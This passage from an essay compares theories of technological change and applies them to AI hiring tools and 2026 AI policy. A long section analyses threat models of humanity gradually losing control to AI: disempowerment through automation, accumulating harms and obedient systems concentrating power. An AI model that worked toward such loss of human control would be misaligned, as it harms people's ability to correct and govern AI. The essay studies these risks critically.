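Closure comes when the groups stop arguing and take one design for granted. They only need to believe that someone has solved the original problem. The makers of the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this move rhetorical closure.

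Groups can also reach closure by changing the problem a technology is meant to solve. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at it, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, and it beat all its rivals on the track. Racers and the public accepted the tyre as a way to go fast. By 1898, 19 years after the Bicyclette, people understood "safety bicycle" without explanation to mean a low machine with a chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

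### Who sets the test

A determinist could equally tell the story of the tyre. Race organisers soon had to give riders on high-wheelers a considerable head start, and before long no serious racer used one, which looks like competitive selection. Pinch and Bijker reply that speed may not be the most important thing about a bicycle, and that a race may be a poor test of speed on ordinary roads. Competition determined which bicycle won, but by a standard that people had chosen.

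This is probably the best constructivist reply to Dafoe, though it is stronger in some settings than in others. An employer who judges a screening system by how many applications it processes per hour will buy a different system from one who checks how the new staff are doing two years later. A government can change what counts as success across a whole market by making firms pay for the harm they cause. The reply is weaker in war, where the enemy determines much of what counts as success.

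The bicycle study also supports less than readers might take from it. According to Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, the approach holds that technical facts leave several designs possible, so the one that emerges could have been different. But choosing a different design still leaves people with bicycles. Similarly, if the harm comes from nearly every employer using some AI screening tool, choosing a better tool might not remove it.

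Pinch and Bijker are more convincing when they warn that a technology's success doesn't explain why it succeeded. Their example is Bakelite, an early plastic. For about ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, few people recognised how useful it was. Then, in 1918, suppliers dumped war stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete. Similarly, if most employers use a product, that doesn't show it was the best one available.

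### AI before closure

Almost everyone involved in hiring sees a résumé screener differently. The company that sells it sees a product that ranks people. An employer may see a way to get through hundreds of applications for each vacancy, and a recruiter may see either relief from drudgery or a threat to her job. The applicant sees a barrier to getting the job. The EU's AI Act classifies such systems as "high-risk". The tool, environment and agent framings are also examples of interpretive flexibility, because people apply all three to the same software.

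Members of these groups also disagree with each other. Rich Hickey and Huahai are both programmers, but they disagree about whether a language model is a tool. Pinch and Bijker would probably split such a group, as they separated women cyclists from other cyclists.

Some groups can end the argument without resolving it. An employer could achieve rhetorical closure by announcing that "a human makes the final decision". Complaints may then die down even though the human sees only the applications the system has passed on. Applicants who dislike AI screening might also come to accept it if it gave them an answer within a day. The problem they cared about would have changed from unfairness to waiting, but the system could still favor machine-written résumés.

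Public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on set tasks, may do for AI what the race track did for the tyre. They give developers a clear target and buyers a simple reason to switch. Schools that care whether pupils still learn to write have no comparable ranking, so their problem gets less attention.

The term "safety bicycle" took 19 years to acquire a settled meaning, and ChatGPT is only four years old. But historians could count those 19 years only afterwards, and people still arguing over AI can't tell how long the argument will last.

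### Consequences and missing groups

Langdon Winner made the best-known objection to this approach in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He complained that constructivists explain in detail how a technology came to exist and then lose interest in what it does to people. Pinch and Bijker, for example, explain why bicycles have air tyres but say little about how bicycles changed the lives of riders and the people around them, which is the kind of knowledge a risk assessment depends on.

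Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A technology may affect people who had no voice in its design, and powerful groups can keep an issue off the agenda so that no dispute arises for a sociologist to study. His objection applies to the résumé screener. Researchers are supposed to find relevant groups by looking for people who talk about a technology in the same way, and that method would miss applicants who never learn why the screener rejected them.

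Constructivists have a partial answer. Pinch and Bijker did include women and anti-cyclists, and they wrote that a description of each group should cover its power and economic strength where these matter. In reply to Winner, *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* points to Bijker's later work as a sign that leading constructivists were paying more attention to practical problems. So the approach can include people without a voice once somebody has noticed them, but it is much less help in noticing them. Cui and colleagues found the effect on workers who wrote their own letters by comparing outcomes across millions of applications. Listening to the groups in a dispute would not have revealed it.

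Winner's complaint about power also has a practical side. A company that trains models and a person who applies for jobs may each have an interpretation of AI, but only the company can retrain the model. So even if a design could have been different, the people it harms may have had no way to change it.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes (1994), in *Technological Momentum*, thought that determinists and constructivists each described part of the process. In his account, society shapes a large technical system most while the system is young, and the system shapes society more as it grows. He attributed this momentum to specialised machinery, huge structures and the bureaucracies that run them, as well as to money and expertise. Dafoe's category of "technological momentum" follows this idea.

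His German example shows how these can keep a system going after its purpose has gone. During the First World War, the chemical company BASF built large plants to make nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives. After the war, demand was too small to keep the plants busy. The company had costly high-pressure equipment and staff who were expert in using it, so its managers looked for something else to make. They began with methanol and then invested heavily in making petrol from coal. When the Nazis came to power, they ordered large amounts of the petrol, and Hughes thinks momentum carried the firm into their plan for economic self-sufficiency.

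AI companies and their suppliers could end up in a similar position. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the owners of new data centres would have a strong reason to find other work for the computers, whether or not anyone had asked for it. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips become outdated within years, while a dam lasts for generations. Companies that must keep replacing their equipment have more chances to change course, though they may buy more of the same.

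Hughes didn't think momentum was unstoppable. In 1905 General Electric founded the Electric Bond and Share Company, a holding company that controlled electricity suppliers across the United States. By the 1920s it rivalled a large railway company in investment, customers and political influence. Investors in holding companies lost heavily in the Depression, the public turned against them, and in 1935 Congress barred these companies from combining utilities that were not physically adjacent. The law changed who could control the electricity supply, while Americans went on using electricity.

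Momentum and competition are easy to confuse because both make a technology hard to give up. But a monopoly can have momentum without rivals, and a new firm with no buildings or established habits can face fierce competition. They also need different remedies. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being the first to give up a technology, but people would still need retraining and the loans on a data centre would still have to be repaid.

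### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if society has most influence over a technology early on, acting early is difficult, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of this difficulty to groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

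The letter-writing button on Freelancer.com is a small example. The platform could easily have dropped it at launch, but nobody had measured its effects then. By the time Cui and colleagues published their measurements in 2025, any applicant could get a tailored letter from a general chatbot, so removing the button would have achieved much less.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) shows that Collingridge spent much of his effort on ways around the dilemma, though people often quote it as if he had concluded that control was hopeless. These included corrigibility, which means choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find and fix cheaply, and keeping several options available so that nobody depends on one. He preferred systems made of many small units to systems with a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. He also thought people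 could learn from decisions about similar technologies before they had much experience of the new one, which eases the first half of the dilemma.

An employer could follow this advice by keeping recruiters who can still read applications, having them check a random sample of rejections, and signing a contract that is easy to leave. These steps would make it easier to stop using the screener, but they would not reduce the disadvantage of giving it up while rivals keep theirs.

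### Cases of restraint

People have slowed or refused technologies many times, but there is disagreement about which cases count. *No True Scotland*, an essay by criticalmaas written with AI in mind, argues that people dismiss awkward examples on the grounds that the society wasn't a "real" technological civilisation. The essay considers five criteria for making that distinction, including monumental buildings and a role in the industrial revolution, and finds none of them defensible. It proposes including such cases and then deciding how much weight each deserves.

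That order seems right, but for AI the most weight should go to cases in which people gave something up while under competitive pressure. Japan was sheltered from such pressure during its two centuries without guns, so its example counts for less than its length suggests.

In 1978 Austrians voted by about 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The money already spent on the plant did not decide the matter, which counts against the strongest versions of the momentum argument. But Austria could get electricity in other ways, including from its neighbours, so it gave up little by refusing. A town can also refuse a data centre, but its residents will still apply for jobs through AI systems that run elsewhere.

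Biologists slowed their own research before anyone had been hurt. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. Governments later loosened the rules, when the feared accidents had not happened. This was a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since the researchers acted while change was easy and adjusted as they learned. The people building the most advanced AI also work in a fairly small number of organisations, and many of them are worried, but unlike the biologists, most of them work for companies whose income depends on going ahead.

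Countries succeeded in limiting CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, despite real commercial competition. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing trade. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. AI also depends on a few suppliers, especially of advanced chips, which gives governments a comparable point of control, but it has no obvious substitute that does the same work without the risk.

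The worst precedent for an agreement on AI is probably the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built up an enormous programme. The convention gave other countries no means to inspect it. Software is also easy to hide. Very large training runs are harder to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, so an agreement about them would be easier to check than one about how people use the finished models.

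AI is useful to ordinary people in more ways than any of these technologies was. People are therefore less likely to refuse AI altogether than they were to refuse any of these technologies, and more likely to refuse particular uses of it.

### The political response in 2026

Competition and momentum have left people some room to object. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

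In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation in November. The leading laboratories would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Government could block risky training, and a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

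The letter and the plan both fit Dafoe's theory quite well. A chief executive who thought his company could slow down alone without losing much would have less need for a law binding his rivals. Sacks could also be right about some of the details, since a large laboratory can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small one.

This sort of warning risks prompting a government to start its own programme. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The letter helped start the American bomb programme, but Germany, it turned out, never made a sustained effort of its own. As a sensible precaution, the employees' letter asks for an international effort instead of a national one, but the signatories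 can't control how a government reads it.

Technology and Society also criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI in 2025 as an outside force acting on Americans. His remedies then, such as a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich, mostly dealt with AI's effects. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, as Reason (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. So describing AI in determinist terms did not make Sanders passive.

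In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It considers strong legislation much more likely now, although a bill would still need Trump's signature. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027.

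The employees' request, Amodei's plan and the Sanders bill were all still proposals in early December, but the European Union did change its law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators could agree quickly to ban one harmful use that few respectable companies depend on, but they gave companies more time to meet duties that would affect ordinary business.

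The earlier date applies to résumé screeners, whose suppliers and users would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. The delay may produce better rules, because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. It also gives employers 16 more months to build their hiring around these systems before the duties apply. The American proposals would do little for applicants in the meantime, since they mainly concern how laboratories build the most powerful models. Winner would recognise this pattern, in which the people who build AI had a large part in deciding which of its problems reached the agenda and job applicants had almost none.

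## Does gradual loss of control depend on the environment framing?

The American proposals of 2026 mostly concern AI that becomes too powerful too quickly. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a way people could lose control even if that never happens and no AI system disobeys anyone. Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in early 2025, and a leading machine learning conference published this version later that year. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, estimates a 70% to 80% chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100.

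Their argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour and thought.
2. AI can remove that need.
3. People's deliberate controls, such as voting and consumer choice, then weaken as well.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. The result may be irreversible.

If these premises hold when AI is only an obedient tool used by competing firms and states, then calling AI a tool does not rebut the argument.

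### Why institutions need people

The first premise is about institutions' dependence on people, which existed long before AI. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, whatever it thinks of them. A general has to consider whether soldiers will obey an order to fire on a crowd. In the United States, pay and benefits make up more than half of national income, and household spending accounts for about two-thirds of GDP, so firms need people as workers and customers.

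Countries that live off oil roughly show what happens when the dependence weakens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that don't rely on their citizens' labour for revenue, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and health care, but most citizens there have little say in who governs them. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs most of its people to work. The oil states therefore give some support to the first premise, while Norway suggests that strong institutions can hold out for a while.

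The second premise requires AI that can do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, but not AI with aims of its own. Obedient AI makes the problem worse. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, clerks can leak documents, and workers can strike. These acts have limited what rulers and owners could do, and replacing people with machines that always obey removes that limit.

Both premises therefore hold if AI is a tool. The environment framing still helps us see who is affected. A nurse who has never used a chatbot loses bargaining power once her hospital could manage without nurses, even if it keeps her on.

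Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. To use invented figures, suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year and household spending directs 68 of them. Decades later, the economy produces 1,000 units and household spending directs 136. People consume twice as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because the share of the economy their spending directs has fallen from 68% to under 14%. In absolute disempowerment, people also become unable to meet their needs, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. The paper compares people in this condition to "cattle in an industrial farm".

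An assessor who looked only at living standards would miss relative disempowerment, because living standards would be rising. People could reasonably disagree about whether to mind it. Someone who has twice as much and lives in peace might not care what the other 864 units are for. She might start to care when she wants something changed and finds that nobody needs her agreement.

### Votes, laws and culture

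Retired people seem to count against the third premise. Employers don't need their work, yet in many democracies they are among the best-protected groups, largely because they vote. But their case may not generalise, because pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and no country has ever had almost everyone retired at once.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to gradually lose control of government. Politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and even for knowing what the law is. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that this would be fine if the AI were well aligned, and that every citizen could have an AI to represent her political interests. But even if the drafting tool is obedient, a legislator can still end up approving text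 she can't evaluate. The problem depends on whether people can check the work, as it did with Karnofsky's Tool AI.

The argument needs the environment framing most when it deals with culture. Davidson thinks that people who keep their money will also keep control of culture, because AI may produce most of the content but people will still choose what to consume. He adds that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replied under Davidson's notes that this treats consumers' preferences as fixed, when "to some extent culture is what the consumers are made of". He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but influence what Elon Musk thinks.

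This is close to Postman's idea of a medium as the substance in which a culture grows, and it has the same weakness as Sacasas's claim about judgment. Few people doubt that media influence what people want, but nobody has shown that AI-made culture would turn people against their own interests. Another commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that AI makes engaging content very cheap. Even if groups friendly to humans paid for only 1% of it, that 1% might still hold people's attention, provided people liked it better. Someone who rejects the cultural part of the argument can still accept the economic part.

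The fourth premise explains why a setback in one area might spread to others. People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Companies that profit from replacing workers would then have a reason to spend some of that profit on lobbying and swaying public opinion, and success would make them richer. This can happen even when AI tools work as their users intend. No single purchase of AI has such an effect, so an assessor has to look at many purchases together, as the environment framing suggests.

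In a comment under Davidson's notes, one of the co-authors objected that culture and the economy might not reinforce each other in a way that keeps people in power, and could "easily go the opposite way". Davidson replied that the paper had left him unsure why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another good, given that they start out good. The fourth premise allows both outcomes. For example, rich and organised citizens could use the state to stay rich and organised. If anything determines the direction, it is the loss of bargaining power in the second premise.

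### If AI obeys, who gives the orders?

In a 2025 interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud why human ownership of AI isn't protection enough. If people owned all the AI systems, they would receive the profits and be richer than ever. Duvenaud thought setting up protections of this kind was a great idea.

Davidson takes the objection further, arguing that if wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns capital, and the owners are human. Even if AI systems could earn wages, developers could produce more of them so easily that their pay would fall to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects extreme concentration of power among a few humans. He doesn't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control too, since each would have an honest and brilliant adviser to warn them. He thinks there are coherent scenarios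 in which everyone loses control even though alignment is solved, but guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so people who live on investments instead of wages depend more on the state. As another commenter put it, someone who can work won't starve if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension might. Kulveit also gave the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has no real say over them.

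The English monarchy is a less helpful example for Kulveit than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, its kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. Later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. On this reading, the monarchy is a precedent for a takeover in which some rulers fall by force and others surrender to avoid it.

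Kulveit has a better argument when he asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as an institution, officials could end up approving decisions that no person made. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. Both can happen while the AI does what it is told and breaks no rules.

Davidson seems to be right that the paper doesn't show why everyone would lose control if AI were reliably obedient. But a citizen with no capital or office would lose about as much influence if a hundred people held the power as if nobody did. The remedies differ, though. If a hundred people hold the power, the tool framing still works well, because others can identify them and try to take some of it back through taxes, courts or a revolt. But replacing leaders won't help if every leader is only keeping up with rivals.

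### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different kind of gradual path. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and those who no longer trust the news can't agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional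 conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most of these problems begin with somebody using or misusing a tool, so an assessor using the tool framing could find nearly all of them. Interactions between them are harder to find, because the person who audits trading software doesn't usually study fake news. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

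She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid-19, which turned from a local outbreak into a global emergency within months. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within two years.

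The two accounts also need different evidence. Growing fragility, such as banks and hospitals that fail together, would support Kasirzadeh's account, but Kulveit and colleagues could be right even if nothing failed.

### Conflict and resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised both accounts in August 2026 in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that they are technologically determinist in structure because AI advances, society changes in response, and that response hardly ever changes the course of AI. He also objects that all the feedback in them makes the risk worse, and that they leave out organised conflict and so show people sliding passively towards catastrophe.

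Jedlička thinks this is bad sociology. People act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can cause a run that ruins it. Beliefs about AI can likewise produce movements, strikes and laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or independence to it.

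He also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone in the same way. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI, so AI may spread differently in each place.

His own proposal is to separate the technological singularity, an expected point at which AI advances beyond recognition, from a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of such AI becomes strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. The social singularity could come first and might then prevent the technological one. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 fit this idea, though they have not yet changed much about how AI is developed or regulated.

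The charge about feedback is mostly accurate for Kasirzadeh. In her scenario, protests and riots only deepen the crisis, and when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. She includes temporary recoveries in a diagram of the decline, but doesn't explain what would cause them.

The charge is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss how people could use the state and culture to defend their position, and explain why this might fail. Jedlička himself observes that they expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. They consider conflict but assume who would win it, and Jedlička would have a better complaint if he objected to that assumption. They also aren't determinists in the strong sense. In their account, as in Dafoe's, competition between people drives change, and they propose ways to alter the outcome.

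Past revolts against machines had mixed results, so they don't show who would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers of 1812, and the textile machines stayed. Jedlička writes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But in the Swing Riots, poor and badly organised labourers slowed a technology down. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale.

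Most of these precedents have a problem that Jedlička doesn't address. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and the screenwriters had power in 2023 because studios needed scripts. If the second premise is true, replacing workers also removes their best means of objecting to being replaced. Resistance should then be strongest early, while people are still needed, and weaker later, however angry they are. Sabotage and voting don't depend on labour in the same way, but AI could help governments police sabotage and perhaps manipulate voting.

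This means Jedlička can't count on resistance growing as the harm grows, though his argument could still hold because early resistance might be enough. He admits that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His paper adds ways events could depart from those scenarios, but he says it doesn't offer a procedure for working out which of them people would take.

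### Noticing without stopping it

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, many people could see what was happening and still fail to coordinate, because anyone who held back alone would face competitive pressure. Companies that pressed ahead would have more money to spend on persuading everyone else, and states would have better means of influencing their citizens just when citizens needed to organise.

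Davidson, though a critic, tried to make this case as strong as he could for the leaders too. There might be hundreds of them, spread across governments and companies. They wouldn't expect to die, so their selfish reasons to act would be modest. They would also tend to adopt beliefs that justified what they were already doing. Two countries might want a treaty but be unable to check each other's AI. An inspector would need to see all the training data and code, and each country would fear that the inspector was passing on its secrets. A co-author added that even when cooperation would benefit everybody, there is often no obviously fair way to share the benefit.

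Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but was not persuaded. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks AI could help them negotiate. He also suggests leaving much of the problem for later, because people could study a slow loss of influence as it happened and use better AI to fix it, whereas a sudden coup might be over before anyone could respond.

That advice is only good if people can still act when they need to, and the third premise denies that they can. Climate change is slow, and scientists have studied it closely for decades, but governments have found it hard to act on what they know. They did act on CFCs, though, so slow problems aren't hopeless.

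Kulveit and colleagues have shown how people could lose influence even if nobody intends it and AI systems do as they are told. They haven't shown how strong the pressures are, so nobody can say whether resistance would overcome them. Jedlička has shown that a smooth decline is unlikely, which matters to anyone planning around a steady trend. But an uneven decline, with strikes, riots and changes of government, can still leave most of a country's people powerless.

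### Were institutions ever on people's side?

The argument assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well to begin with, which some readers dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared US policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. Other researchers have since pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on most of those questions, so the majority often got what it wanted anyway.

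Kulveit and colleagues answer in a footnote that they claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment existing institutions have, not that those institutions are just or satisfy everyone. This saves the first premise but makes the threat harder to measure. If people had little influence over policy in 2002, when nearly every business needed them, then being needed can't have given them much.

Rulers' need for labour may have protected people from worse treatment. One commenter on Davidson's notes observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and connected this with the governments' need for them. There have been enormous exceptions, such as the famine of 1959 to 1961, when tens of millions of Chinese peasants died under a government that depended on their harvests. The need for labour gives rulers a reason to keep people alive,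 but rulers can be too ignorant or fanatical to act on it.

The poor starting point also affects which remedies would work. Preserving present institutions would be enough if they worked well, but if they already respond mainly to money, preserving them while AI makes a few people much richer could speed up the loss of control.

### What "permanent" would mean

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that no single authority sets humanity's goals, which emerge from billions of people acting through markets, culture and institutions. The paper therefore defines control as humanity's collective capacity to "set and reset" the goals that determine its future. The word "reset" is useful because people who delegate a decision and can take it back have not lost control of it, even if they never do take it back.

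This helps with Davidson's question of whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. He thinks refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake if AI is more competent and less selfish than human officials. Someone can agree with him and still want to be able to cancel the arrangement. That ability has to be tested in practice. A hospital may have a legal right to stop using its diagnostic system, but the right is worth little if no doctor on staff can make a diagnosis without it.

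Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require two things for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic way to get it back. They write $H(t)$ for the influence people have at time $t$, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, and a separate quantity for the prospects:

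$$Q = P(\text{influence is kept or restored} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is some hazardous process, such as handing over more and more decisions to AI. $H$ can be low while $Q$ is high, as in an occupied country whose people may have almost no influence but whose allies are a month away. A prosperous democracy could have a high $H$ and a low $Q$ if its citizens still decide most things but are training no one who could run the country without AI.

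Nobody has a way to measure either number, and it is unclear whose influence they should count. If a thousand people direct civilisation and eight billion don't, a scale for "humanity" could give almost any answer. People can also have less control over their own lives without humanity as a whole losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies people whose conversations with chatbots distort their beliefs or values, and treats the loss described by Kulveit and colleagues as more structural and permanent.

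Permanence is the hardest claim to support, because no length of time proves that people can't recover. A dictatorship that has lasted 70 years may still fall. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for evidence of why restoration would remain impossible, not only evidence that the loss was large or lasted a long time.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers one explanation for gradual loss of control. Governments devote their money and attention to visible crises, so experts who plan for the long term leave or get reassigned. Rebuilding that expertise would take resources from the next crisis, so governments never find it worthwhile. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people can challenge decisions and neglected problems get a guaranteed minimum of attention. The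 mechanism is plausible, but the time estimates are very weak evidence because they follow from equations that Sahoo chose and did not fit to any real government.

A loss of control might also last for simpler reasons. Skills disappear when the people who have them retire. Many dictatorships have ended when soldiers changed sides, which an army of machines doesn't do. Both reasons apply even to obedient tools, so the fifth premise doesn't require AI to be an agent or to alter anyone's judgment. It does require somebody, or some rivalry between states, to keep the machines running against the wishes of most people.

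### Proposed responses

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support human participation. Democracies could become faster and more representative, perhaps with AI delegates that act for individual citizens. They also want research on how to align a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems, because aligning each system with its developer isn't enough.

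Narayanan and Kapoor would accept most of these measures. But as AI becomes more reliable, firms have less reason to pay for human oversight. A law would therefore eventually have to make every competitor pay for it, solely to keep people able to refuse.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a state that relies on a token tax gets its revenue from AI, as an oil state gets its revenue from oil, so the tax would pay people without making the government depend on them.

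Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from AI taxes and legally requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. Alaska has a similar fund, built from oil revenue, that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half. A former legislator and two others sued and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, and the state's employers and government still needed their labor.

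## Is AI already acting as an environment?

Employers elsewhere also still need most of their staff, but AI could change the conditions people work in well before it replaces them. If that is happening, AI should be affecting people who don't use it, making it harder to opt out, changing people's abilities or options, or having effects that appear only when many people use it.

### How many people use AI

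The Census Bureau's latest figure is that 25.0% of US businesses use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In early autumn, about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

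The trend is harder to interpret than the level because the Bureau has changed its question twice. In November 2025 it stopped asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services and started asking whether they used it in any business function. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that this change raised the measured share from about 10% to about 18%. Since October 2026, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI, because of an executive order. The new wording might make some businesses that use AI hesitate to say yes, such as a plumber who writes invoices with a chatbot.

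About half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third use it regularly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use is 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

US workers spent at most 3.5% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2024, according to figures Narayanan and Kapoor used. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that this share had reached 6.3% by May 2026, and that generative AI saved an estimated 2.2% of work hours. The models improved far more than that over the same period, so the prediction that AI's effects on society would lag behind its capabilities has held up fairly well so far.

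Reach is not one of the criteria, because a technology with few users can affect everyone, as nuclear weapons do. But when a technology has few users, researchers have plenty of non-users to study, and any effect that depends on nearly everyone taking part is limited.

### Jobs

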